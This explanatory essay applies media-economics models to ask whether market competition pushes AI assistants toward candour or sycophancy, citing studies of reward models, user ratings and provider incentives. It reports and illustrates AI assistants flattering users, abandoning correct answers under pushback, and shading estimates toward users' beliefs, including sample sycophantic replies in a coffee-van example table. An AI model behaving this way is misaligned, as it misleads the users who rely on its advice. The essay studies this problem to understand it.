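# Whether competition among AI assistant providers rewards candour or agreeableness

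## What would it mean for competition to reward candour?

AI assistants are general-purpose chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People use them to write, look things up, produce code and get advice. The companies that train and sell them ("providers") compete for many of the same users, and several advertise an assistant that is honest or seeks the truth. Providers also track how many users liked an answer and how many came back the following week, and an assistant that agrees with people may do well on both measures. So it is an open question whether competition makes assistants more honest or more flattering.

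### Candour, agreeableness, sycophancy and warmth

Candour means telling users what the evidence supports, including unwelcome facts, criticism and "I don't know". Agreeableness is a tendency to affirm a user's views, plans and self-image, whether or not they deserve it. An agreeable assistant is often right because users often are. Sycophancy is a narrower term for changing the substance of an answer toward what the user wants to hear, making it less accurate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user signals a belief or wish, the answer shifts toward it, and accuracy or independent judgment suffers, so agreement alone does not qualify. Warmth is a friendly and empathetic tone.

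In ordinary speech, a sycophant flatters people to gain something. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, compared human and machine sycophancy and traced the machine kind to training data, optimisation targets and design choices. Any motive would belong to the people who choose the targets.

An answer's tone and substance can vary independently, as an invented case shows. A user plans to leave her job next month and open a coffee van. She needs to sell 110 cups a day to break even, and her budget assumes 200. In a three-week trial she sold 60 a day. She writes that she has dreamed of this for years and asks whether the plan is sound.

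| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | "I can see how much this means to you, and running a trial was a smart move. But 60 cups a day is a long way below the 110 you need. Keep the job for now and try two other pitches." | "No. You sold 60 cups a day and need 110. Do not resign on these figures." |
| Sycophantic | "What a brave plan! Trials always run low, and your passion will bring people in. Go for it." | "The plan is sound. Trial sales understate demand, and 200 cups is a reasonable assumption. Give notice this month." |

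Sycophancy is easiest to miss when the assistant agrees with the user without praising them, and it may also be most persuasive then. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an assistant that either kept a balanced position or shifted toward the user's opinion, in a complimentary or a neutral tone. Shifting toward the user's opinion lowered trust when the assistant was complimentary and raised trust when its tone was neutral.

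Experimenters can hold an assistant's tone fixed while varying the substance of its replies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes studies in which agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants received identical instructions on tone. Separating tone from substance is harder in a trained model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models tuned for warmth made more errors, and the increase was largest when the user had stated a false belief.

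Researchers do not agree on where sycophancy begins. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 specialists to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. Dropping a correct answer after the user objects was rated highest. Unwarranted praise also scored high, while deferential language and softened feedback were rated near neutral on average. Under the definitions above, an assistant can be gentle and still candid, but it fails at candour if it leaves out a criticism the user needs, even where specialists hesitate to call that sycophancy.

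### How raters' tastes pass into a model

A provider starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text from a large amount of writing, and trains it further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then it writes responses to many prompts, reward signals score them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether a response is correct or safe, while preference training uses signals that measure whether people like it.

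People's judgments usually reach the assistant through a stand-in. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The provider fits a reward model, a second model that predicts their picks by giving every answer a score r, and trains the assistant to score well. The standard formula makes the raters' choice depend on the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

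In the idealised case, training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β stands for how hard the training pushes. A mild lean among raters can grow considerably along the way. Say that raters pick an answer endorsing a user's mistake over one correcting it 62 times in 100. That corresponds to a score lead of about 0.5. With β at 2, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, so a model that used to endorse the mistake 30% of the time now does so about 54% of the time. (The figures are made up; the arithmetic follows from the formulas.)

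*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the classic evidence that raters do favour agreeable answers. The team tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long since replaced, and found sycophancy in every one. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, and gave up correct answers when the user asked "are you sure?". Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The team also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the data that Anthropic used to train its reward models. Of the 23 features they used to describe each pair, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which one the rater had picked.

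Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. Training against the reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. The 2023 paper therefore supports the claim that raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy alongside other causes, which is weaker than the claim people often take from it.

In a later paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that light training pressure increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher, on average, than correcting ones. They then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt in a set where the user had made a mistake, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.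 Selecting harder for reward made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. Preference training thus pushes toward correction more often than not.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training. Every base model deferred to claims in the question, before any training on human ratings. Caving in when a user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with assistant training. Ye and colleagues surveyed specialists, 88.7% of whom agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. The open-model results support that view for caving in but not for deference.

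Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. This matters for commercial products because users who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions, while paid raters usually judge answers to other people's.

### What providers sell and what they measure

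Providers earn money from individuals, mostly through subscriptions, and from businesses. OpenAI offers individuals a free plan and three further tiers, listed in its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* as Go, Plus and Pro. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said half came from businesses and half from consumers, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Free users bring in no subscription money, but they may become subscribers, and their clicks give providers data.

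Before a release, a provider can run an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of the product and compares what they do. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and usage patterns. The clicks and choices are approval signals, which measure whether users liked an answer, and they arrive within seconds. Retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month, takes longer to observe but is more closely tied to revenue.

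In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came for, that it watches daily, weekly and monthly return as a sign of usefulness, and that people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe "for the long haul". If this optimistic view is right, OpenAI has a commercial incentive to make ChatGPT candid. But people also return to things that are merely pleasant, and OpenAI can't tell from retention alone why they came back. Approval signals have misled the company at least once, in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that had done well in A/B tests and withdrew it within days as too sycophantic.

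### Advice that users can and cannot check

Markets reward quality when buyers can recognise it, whether before or after they buy. How easily users can judge an assistant's answer depends on the question. Code that fails usually does so within minutes, and the user can trace the failure to the assistant. A wrong answer about tax may not surface for two years, by which time the user may have forgotten that it came from the assistant. The coffee van is somewhere in between, since if the business fails, the cause could be the advice, the weather or the coffee.

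Users never discover some of an assistant's errors. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister and asks whether he was in the right. The assistant hears only his side. If it flatters him, he doesn't apologise, the two drift apart, and he concludes that she was unreasonable, as the assistant had agreed. He never sees what an apology would have done, so the bad advice still looks good to him. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards.

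Cheng (2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. The paper argues that unwarranted affirmation on such matters carries risks that it doesn't carry on factual questions, such as people acting on a selective reading of events. Du and colleagues note that human flattery often has an audience that may ridicule it, whereas an assistant usually flatters in private.

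It is hard to establish how much use falls on each side of the line. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a large study of ChatGPT messages in which guidance made up 28.3% of use, writing 28.1% and information-seeking 21.3%. Guidance covers far more than quarrels, and users can test much of it. Still, a large share of what people ask for is advice of some kind, and approval signals come in before users have tested even the advice they can check.

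The same distinction applies to training. When a test suite or proof checker can score an answer, a provider can reward correctness directly, without a rater's opinion. No such checker exists for an answer about the quarrel, so the provider has to rely on somebody's judgment, often the user's.

### Three outcomes, and how to recognise them

Competition rewards candour if a provider that supplies more of it ends up with more users or more revenue than it would have had otherwise. This differs from the claims that users like candour and that candour is good for them. A trait that users like can bring a provider more business, but it doesn't always. Users might enjoy flattery and still pick an assistant for its price or its skill at coding. The Straits Times attributed OpenAI's recovery in 2026 to new models, price cuts and AI agents, none of which has much to do with candour. An employer might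 also pay for a blunt assistant that the staff find irritating. An A/B test can't show whether competition rewards candour, because it compares two versions of one provider's product and includes no rivals.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show that people can like an assistant less without measurably benefiting less from it. They randomly assigned people to versions of one model, including one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When repeatedly challenged, that version gave accurate answers 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. People rated it less respectful and less satisfying, but the emails they revised with its feedback were neither significantly better nor significantly worse. The emails measure only one small kind of benefit. Participants also did not choose between providers, so the study does not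 show whether competition rewards candour.

Competition could lead to three broad outcomes. The first is differentiation, in which a provider wins users by offering candour that its rivals do not. The second is a race toward agreeableness, in which each provider softens its assistant for fear of losing users to a softer one. In the third, the market splits into segments, with validating products for users who want validation and critical ones for users who want criticism. In the table, the default is the model and manner that a user gets without changing any setting.

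| Outcome | Measured behaviour | User choices | Product ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiation on candour | For: one provider's assistant stays clearly less sycophantic than the rest, or rivals follow it down. Against: assistants sold as honest flatter as much as others. | For: users switch to the candid assistant, or pay more for it, because of its candour. Against: it loses users when it criticises them. | For: candour is the default and the selling point. Against: the provider drops it or hides it in a menu. |
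| Race toward agreeableness | For: sycophancy rises from release to release across providers. Against: it falls while competition intensifies. | For: users leave after an assistant becomes more critical and return when it softens. Against: they leave because it flatters. | For: critical modes disappear. Against: providers withdraw flattering versions and lose nothing by it. |
| Separate segments | For: products or settings differ in what they tell the same user. Against: they differ only in tone. | For: users sort themselves by taste and stay put. Against: most want both things at different times, or never touch the settings. | For: validating and critical products sell side by side, perhaps to different buyers. Against: every provider converges on one manner. |

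OpenAI gave a reason to expect segments in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". Offering a choice of personalities segments the market by candour only if the personalities give different advice. If the cheerful and dry versions both tell the coffee-van owner "not yet", the provider has segmented by warmth.

Measured behaviour is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, but it also has problems. One good method is to give an assistant the same task twice, with the user leaning opposite ways, and see how far the answers diverge. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) applies this method to 30 tasks, across models and over time. The method needs no right answer, so it can be used for disputes. Other tests measure different things and can produce contradictory rankings. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks,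 one ranking Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and the other ranking it as the least. The first measures giving way on facts, and the second measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. A provider could truthfully claim progress on one while its assistant got worse on the other.

Most tests also access the model through the interface for software developers, whereas ordinary users use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that providers commonly tune the app for warmth and rapport. A score from the developer interface may therefore not describe the product with which providers compete for consumers.

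## If users enjoy agreement, do rival providers all flatter or divide the market?

Some users may simply enjoy agreement, much as some radio listeners enjoy country music. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how competing sellers respond to such tastes, first in radio and later in news. Their models predict that rival providers will all flatter under some conditions and divide the market under others.

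### When a minority taste gets its own provider

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner published a model of radio programming in which each listener has one favourite type of programme and switches off if no station carries it. Every listener is worth the same to a station. Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005), in *The media and advertising*, illustrate the model with television. Suppose that 67% of viewers watch only game shows and the rest watch only sport. Two rival channels will both show game shows, because half of the 67% is slightly more than the whole of the other 33%, and the sports fans get nothing. A single owner of both channels would gain no viewers by showing game shows on both, so it would put sport on one.

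Suppose a share v of assistant users want agreement and the remaining 1 − v want candour. All providers have the same price and quality, each user picks a provider of the kind they prefer, and providers of the same kind split their users evenly. Someone who wants candour but finds only flattering assistants will probably still use one to fix a spreadsheet, whereas Steiner assumed that viewers without their first choice would watch nothing. Beebe (1977) revised the model to let viewers settle for a second choice, and the example below does the same.

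If v, the share of users who prefer a flattering assistant, is 0.546, as in an experiment where people tried both kinds and chose one, two competing providers will both flatter. When one provider flatters, the other gets 45.4% of users if it is candid and 50% if it flatters too. When one is candid, the other gets 54.6% by flattering instead of 50%. Flattering wins more users in either case, so the 45.4% who prefer candour don't get it.

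A third provider changes the result. If the other two flatter, it gets 45.4% of the market by being candid and only 33.3% by flattering too. The flatterers have no reason to switch either, since they have 27.3% each and either one would drop to 22.7% by becoming candid, so the split is stable.

When all n providers flatter, each has 1/n of the market, and one that turns candid gets 1 − v. A provider therefore gains market share by turning candid when 1 − v > 1/n. Since providers care more about revenue than the number of users, a minority segment gets its own provider once it brings in more than 1/n of total revenue.

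Steiner's original assumption, that candour-seekers give up on assistants altogether when all of them flatter, favours candour more. Two flatterers then share only 54.6% of potential users and get 27.3% each, while a candid provider gets 45.4% even with a single rival. The threshold falls from 1/n to 1/(n + 1). In *Market Provision of Public Goods*, Anderson and Coate (1999) make an intermediate assumption, that viewers vary in how much they enjoy their second choice. In the two-provider example, a provider gets more users by being candid unless about 80% or more of candour-seekers would settle for a flatterer. The true figure could well be higher, because so many people use assistants for coding and other chores.

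Candour-seekers may also be worth more money. Let each of them bring in m times as much revenue as another user. If they spend that much on any assistant, perhaps because they use it heavily at work, a lone candid provider earns m(1 − v), while flattering would earn it (v + m(1 − v))/n. Candour pays when

m > v / ((1 − v)(n − 1))

With two providers and v at 0.546, the result reverses once m exceeds 1.20, which means candour-seekers pay a premium of just over 20%. If they pay the premium only for candour, just over 10% is enough, because a provider that flatters them collects none of it.

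Small segments need either many providers or deep pockets:

| Number of providers | Segment must exceed this share of revenue, if its members would settle for flattery | Same threshold, if they would leave instead | Revenue per head that a segment with 10% of users must exceed, as a multiple of other users', if its members would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 9 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 25% | 4.5 |
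| 5 | 20% | 16.7% | 2.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% | 1 |

A minority can also go without because it is too small to cover the cost of serving it. Anderson and Coate describe a radio market in which a quarter of listeners want talk but no talk station can cover its costs, although listeners would value one at more than it costs. The group's absolute size then matters. Waldfogel's *Preference Externalities* (1999) found that American places with more Black residents had more radio stations aimed at Black listeners, while a larger white population did not increase their number. Size is less of an obstacle for assistants. ChatGPT alone had 1.1 billion monthly users in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026), so even 1% of them is 11 million people. A provider can also change an assistant's manner with written instructions, as Naveed and Fain did in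 their experiment, without training a second model.

### How far a newspaper slants

Steiner's model has two kinds of product and nothing in between. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, let the degree of flattery vary. A newspaper receives data d and reports n = d + s, where s is the slant, the gap between what an adviser reports and what its evidence supports. A reader who believes b gets the utility

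U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the basic value of having the news and P is the paper's price. The number χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much the reader likes confirmation. If φ is zero, papers report the data straight and competition only lowers the price. If φ is positive, setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the report that the reader likes best:

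n = [φ/(χ + φ)] · b + [χ/(χ + φ)] · d

The reader's favourite answer is a weighted average of what she believes and what the data show. Suppose the woman with the coffee van, who budgeted for 200 cups a day but sold 60 in her trial, asks how many to plan for. If she likes confirmation as much as she dislikes slant, her favourite answer is 130, which is above the 110 she needs to break even. If she likes confirmation only a third as much as she dislikes slant, her favourite answer is 95, which is still too optimistic but would stop her from resigning because it is below break-even.

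When all readers share a belief, a single newspaper gives them their favourite slant and charges the most they will pay. Two competing papers choose that same slant, and the price falls to zero because the model has no production costs. If one paper reported the data without slant, every reader would value it less, so its rival could charge a little and still keep them all. Adding more competitors makes no difference. Neither do papers slant their news further to compete, because readers dislike slant for its own sake and would leave a paper that overdid it. If assistants work the same way, competing providers will all make their assistants as agreeable as users like, but no more so.

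The outcome is different when readers disagree with one another. If their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single newspaper that serves all of them slants toward the middle, at 0. Two rivals slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, beyond even their most extreme readers, to avoid a price war. When the papers are similar, a small price cut wins over many readers in the middle, so each keeps undercutting the other. A paper that moves away from its rival loses some of those readers but can charge the rest more, and the higher price makes up for the loss until the papers are 3 units apart. Someone who owned both papers would have no rival and would not go beyond the most extreme readers. Competition therefore makes the average reader's news more slanted in this case.

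The two newspapers in the model slant by leaving facts out. A reader who buys both gets the full picture if they slant in opposite directions, because each prints what the other omits. If they slant the same way, reading both is no better than reading the less slanted one. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does, but the benefit goes to people who consult several sources.

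### An assistant can agree with everybody

A newspaper prints one edition for all its readers, so it has to choose whose beliefs to please, whereas an assistant writes a new answer for each user. After a family quarrel, it can side with the brother in one conversation and the sister in another, and neither will see what the other was told. In the newspaper model, this makes each user a separate audience with a single belief, which is the case where rivals all choose the same slant and compete on price. Providers therefore don't need to pick one position and divide the market by opinion, and they have no reason to take positions more extreme than their users' own.

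Current assistants do tailor their answers to the user's views. In the paired-task test from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, each of 102 models from 17 companies gave more arguments, on average, for the user's leaning than against it. A provider's stored information about a user can strengthen the effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a matching user profile directly before a question and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should have corrected or qualified what the user said. The profile raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different persona raised it too, so tailoring is only part of the explanation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise links stored memory profiles to more agreement.

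Adaptation could also remove the need for separate candid and flattering providers. A provider that could tell the two groups of users apart could serve both with one product, as the owner of two television channels served both game-show and sports fans. The value of v would then hardly matter, and the market would be divided within each product. Telling users apart is difficult, though, because someone may ask for harsh feedback and then click thumbs-down on it, and the provider has to decide whether to follow the request or the rating.

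Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, offer a more hopeful theory of adaptation. The providers in their model want to steer users' decisions for their own ends. When each provider can set a separate policy for every user, providers must compete for each user individually. Each user then does about as well as she would with an assistant that fully shared her aims and knew only what all the providers know, as long as the providers' interests differ enough for some weighted mix of them to match hers. When each provider must use one policy for everyone, assistants may convey almost nothing useful even if that condition holds, because a provider may withhold information from all users to influence what some of them do.

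But the users in this theory care only about making good decisions, and they know which assistant helps them most. The theory therefore supports the idea that competition rewards candour only to the extent that users want it. If users also enjoy agreement for its own sake, providers competing for them one at a time have a reason to agree with each of them.

### How strong the taste is, and whose it is

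Ratings suggest that people have a mild preference for agreement on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, with the rest tied. In Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from annotators in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

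The averages leave out a large difference between the datasets on moral and interpersonal questions. When the user's claim on such a question was invalid, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Still, Chatbot Arena's voters are more like the people providers compete for, and they clearly favoured agreement on these questions.

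An average also doesn't show whether there are two kinds of user. If 55% of choices go to the agreeable answer, 55 people in 100 may always want agreement, or everyone may want it 55% of the time. Steiner's argument depends on something like the first case. In the second, a candid provider has no loyal minority to win, though it could still win some of everybody's questions if people use more than one assistant.

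### Users with several assistants

Many people use more than one chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. About half of adults use any chatbot at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), so the average user has tried more than two. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) points out that relying on several is less common than trying them, and reports that 51% of people whose main assistant is Claude use more than one, compared with 38% of those whose main assistant is Gemini. Some of them may still be shopping around. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of assistant users, Claude users who used more models were less satisfied with Claude. Software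 developers also mix providers, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that apps built on language models commonly draw on several.

Using more than one assistant helps a candid provider, which no longer has to be a user's only choice. The coffee-van owner could ask a blunt assistant about her budget and a gentle one about her family troubles. But she will pay for a second subscription only what it adds to the first. In *The advertising-financed business model in two-sided media markets*, Anderson and Jullien (2016) similarly argue that platforms sharing an audience can charge advertisers only for the extra value each platform brings.

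Using several assistants does less to correct slant than the newspaper model would suggest. People interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) checked answers across assistants to catch invented facts. One pasted ChatGPT's output into Gemini to look for supporting evidence, then took the evidence back to ChatGPT and asked whether it was correct. That can catch an error that only one assistant makes, but if both slant toward the user, she is like someone reading two newspapers with the same politics. She would learn more by hiding her view or, if she is asking about a dispute, by asking again as the other party so that the two answers slant in opposite directions.

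### Capability and price

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports that Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding use but only 7% of use overall, which suggests that many people choose it for its skill at coding. In the experiment behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants said after each chat whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the share who wanted it again by 5.6 points. Instructing the model to be more sycophantic lowered that share by 1.5 points, though this effect was only marginally significant. The paper suggests that existing assistants may already be near users' "bliss point", which fits the prediction that slant won't go beyond the level users like best. The experiment did not test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it doesn't show how users would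 respond to more candour.

A small extension of Steiner's model shows what happens when few people choose by manner. Let q be the share of users who do, and assume that they are spread evenly across providers and that everyone else stays put. A provider with market share s turns candid while all its rivals flatter. It gains q(1 − v)(1 − s) from them and loses qvs of its own users, so its share changes by

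q(1 − v − s)

The value of q therefore affects only the size of the reward for candour, while the provider's existing share of users also affects whether there is one. PYMNTS, citing the analytics company Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT at 46.4% of users worldwide at the end of May 2026, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%. With v at 0.546, ChatGPT would lose a little share by becoming the only candid assistant, and either of the other two would gain. Claude would gain 35 percentage points if everyone chose by manner, but only 3.5 if one user in ten did, and a better coding model might easily gain it more than that.

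The rival newspapers move apart so that they can charge more, but a provider has no price to protect on a free plan. Anderson and Gabszewicz describe the equivalent case in broadcasting, which goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling's work of 1929. If two channels want only the largest audience, and viewers pick whichever is closer to their taste, both channels end up in the middle. Subscriptions can help to serve tastes that channels neglect when they compete only for audience size. On this reasoning, free assistants should resemble one another, and any product that stands out for its candour is more likely to be a paid one.

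The free default probably shapes most people's experience. In a survey of American AI users by Ipsos (2026), 62% had done only one or two quick tasks on the day they used AI most in the previous week. People who use an assistant so lightly have little reason to compare its candour with a rival's or to look through its settings. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that people whose employer pays for a subscription are far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans, and that people who pay for their own subscription fall in between. If people want more criticism of their work than of their private lives, those who want candour account for a larger share of providers' revenue than of their users. Providers could then profit from selling candour to businesses and subscribers while keeping the free default agreeable.

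## If users want accuracy but seldom check it, does reputation reward candour?

Some users want the right answer, whether or not it agrees with them. They would reward an accurate assistant if they could recognise one, but most of the time they have only its answers to go on, so they can't tell whether an assistant that contradicts them is right. In some economic models of this problem, advisers end up flattering people even though those people don't want flattery.

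### Why agreement looks like competence

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modelled a newspaper whose readers want only the truth. A high-quality newspaper always knows the truth and prints it, while an ordinary one is right only some of the time and may also misreport what it finds. Readers don't know which kind they are reading, and the newspaper wants them to think well of it.

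The same reasoning applies to an assistant. Say that a tenant asks whether her landlord must return her deposit, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that the answer is yes. An excellent assistant is always right, and an ordinary one finds the right answer 80% of the time. From her point of view, the excellent assistant will say yes with a probability of 70%. An ordinary one that reports honestly will say yes with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, because it has more chances to mistake a yes for a no than the reverse. If she starts out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, her estimate of the chance that she has the excellent one changes as follows:

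- after a yes, it rises to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62) = 53%
- after a no, it falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 44%

Her inference is rational because, given what she believes, a source that contradicts her is more likely to be a poor one. But this gives the provider of an ordinary assistant a reason to turn some noes into yeses. If she never learns the truth, the distortion grows until the ordinary assistant says yes 70% of the time, as an excellent one does, and neither answer affects her opinion of it any more. In the most informative equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing course), the ordinary assistant turns 21% of its noes into yeses.

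By her estimate, the assistant's accuracy drops only from 80% to 78%. The harm falls on users whose belief is false. If the landlord may in fact keep the deposit, the assistant wrongly tells her the opposite 37% of the time instead of 20%. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that such bias can leave everyone worse off, including the newspaper, because readers would pay more for honest reports but the newspaper cannot prove that it is honest.

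The model also suggests that people who seem to prefer agreeable news may be judging accuracy by what they already believe. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of self-described conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News said, compared with less than 15% of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. These people may enjoy confirmation, or they may want accuracy and have only their existing beliefs to judge it by. A thumbs-up on an agreeable answer is ambiguous in the same way. The difference matters because extra newspapers can reduce slant if readers want the truth, but they left it unchanged in the model of readers who enjoy confirmation and share a belief.

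### How feedback and rivals reduce the distortion

Suppose now that the tenant sometimes learns the right answer later, whatever the assistant told her. If the assistant was wrong, she concludes that it is ordinary. Suppose also that the provider shares her initial 70% estimate, cares only about her opinion of its assistant, and has found that the answer is probably no. If she never learns the right answer, saying yes leaves her opinion 9 percentage points higher than saying no would. If she does learn it, saying yes leaves her opinion 15 points lower on average, because the finding is more likely to be right than wrong. The provider therefore does better by honestly saying no if she learns the right answer more than about 38% of the time.

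Competition helps by making the truth more likely to come out. If it emerges by itself in 10% of cases, the tenant needs to see a correct answer from a rival in about 31% of the rest. In the model, rivals know the truth and report it to protect their own reputations. Real assistants are less useful as a check on each other when they share the same knowledge gaps.

When one company owns all the newspapers and they share a reputation, each confirms what the others have printed, so adding more papers doesn't reduce bias. Two apps built on the same model could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

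A newspaper can also have a reason to be honest when its readers disagree. If they are evenly split, a slanted report loses as much credibility with one half as it gains with the other, so the paper does best by reporting what it found. The model also allows a divided market, with one paper slanting toward each group. An assistant lacks this incentive to be honest because it can give a tenant and a landlord different answers.

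### When users check only the answers that surprise them

In the newspaper model, the truth comes out equally often whatever the paper printed. Users of an assistant often have to look for it themselves, and they may be more likely to do so when an answer surprises them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, work out what a provider gains from different answers when users behave this way.

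Their model deals with questions that have a numerical answer, such as what a new kitchen will cost. The company advertises how precise its model is, perhaps with a score on a mathematics test, but the user doesn't know whether the model is as precise on kitchens. Precision is a number β between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight the model's estimate gives to its own evidence, as opposed to what the user already believed. The advertised precision is β_H and the precision in the user's domain, β_L, is lower. During training, the company chooses a rule r for turning the model's best estimate into an answer. If t is the distance of the best estimate from what the user expected, and r(t) is the distance of the answer, then

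- the answer is sycophantic if |r(t)| < |t|
- the answer is exaggerated if |r(t)| > |t|

If a user expects to pay $20,000 and the model's best estimate is $30,000, an answer of $26,000 would be sycophantic and one of $33,000 would be exaggerated.

Nobody in the model rewards agreement. The company only wants the user to believe that the assistant is as precise as advertised, and it chooses the rule that minimises a loss with three parts:

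Loss = KL(Q ‖ P_H) + D₀ · E[α] + E[α · (r(t) − t)²] / (2v_H)

α is the probability that the user checks an answer, and E is the average over answers. The first part measures how far the pattern of answers, Q, differs from the pattern P_H that a model as good as advertised would produce. The second is the penalty from checks on a model that is weaker than advertised. It applies even if the model reports its best estimate truthfully, because a weaker model's estimates tend to be further from the truth. The third is the additional penalty when a check finds that the company has moved an answer away from the model's best estimate. v_H is the uncertainty that would remain even for a model as good as advertised.

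The cost per check in the second part depends only on the two precisions:

D₀ = ½ [ (1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H) − 1 − ln( (1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H) ) ]

With a domain precision of 0.5 and an advertised precision of 0.8, the ratio is 2.5 and D₀ is ½ (1.5 − 0.916), or about 0.29. A typical check of a truthful answer therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is as good as advertised by e^(−0.29), or about 0.75. A user who started at 50% would be at 43% after one such check and 19% after five. Checks lower the user's confidence more when the company advertises a higher precision. If it had advertised 0.95, D₀ would be 3.35, and a single check would typically take the user from 50% to about 3%.

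Theorem 1 covers a user who checks all answers at the same rate, whatever the rate. The best rule then multiplies each answer's distance from her expectation by the same factor. A precise model relies less on what the user already believed, so its answers vary more widely around her expectation, and a weaker model can imitate it by exaggerating. With the precisions above, the factor is 1.26 if she never checks and 1.09 if she always does, so the $30,000 estimate becomes roughly $32,600 or $30,900.

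This is the opposite of what happened to the tenant, because the type of question is different. A weak source contradicts the user more often than a perfect one would on a yes-or-no question, but if it reports honestly, it stays closer to her view on a question of how much. If both models are right, a provider that cares about its reputation has more reason to flatter on "is my plan sound?" than on "how many cups will I sell?".

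Selective checking changes the result for numerical questions. According to Theorem 2, if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, every optimal rule is sycophantic for at least some answers. Staying close to her expectation avoids checks, and each avoided check saves D₀. Suppose that she checks almost every answer that differs noticeably from what she expected, but only a share a of those that match it. Cheng and Reshidi show that some sycophancy is then certain if

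D₀ (1 − a) > ½ ln(β_H/β_L)

With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, this holds whenever she checks fewer than about 19% of the answers that match her expectation. She doesn't need to check surprising answers very often, either. In the paper's illustration, the precisions are 0.3 and 0.97, and the rate of checking rises from zero for expected answers to only 25% for very surprising ones. The best rule is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates and exaggerates only the most surprising ones.

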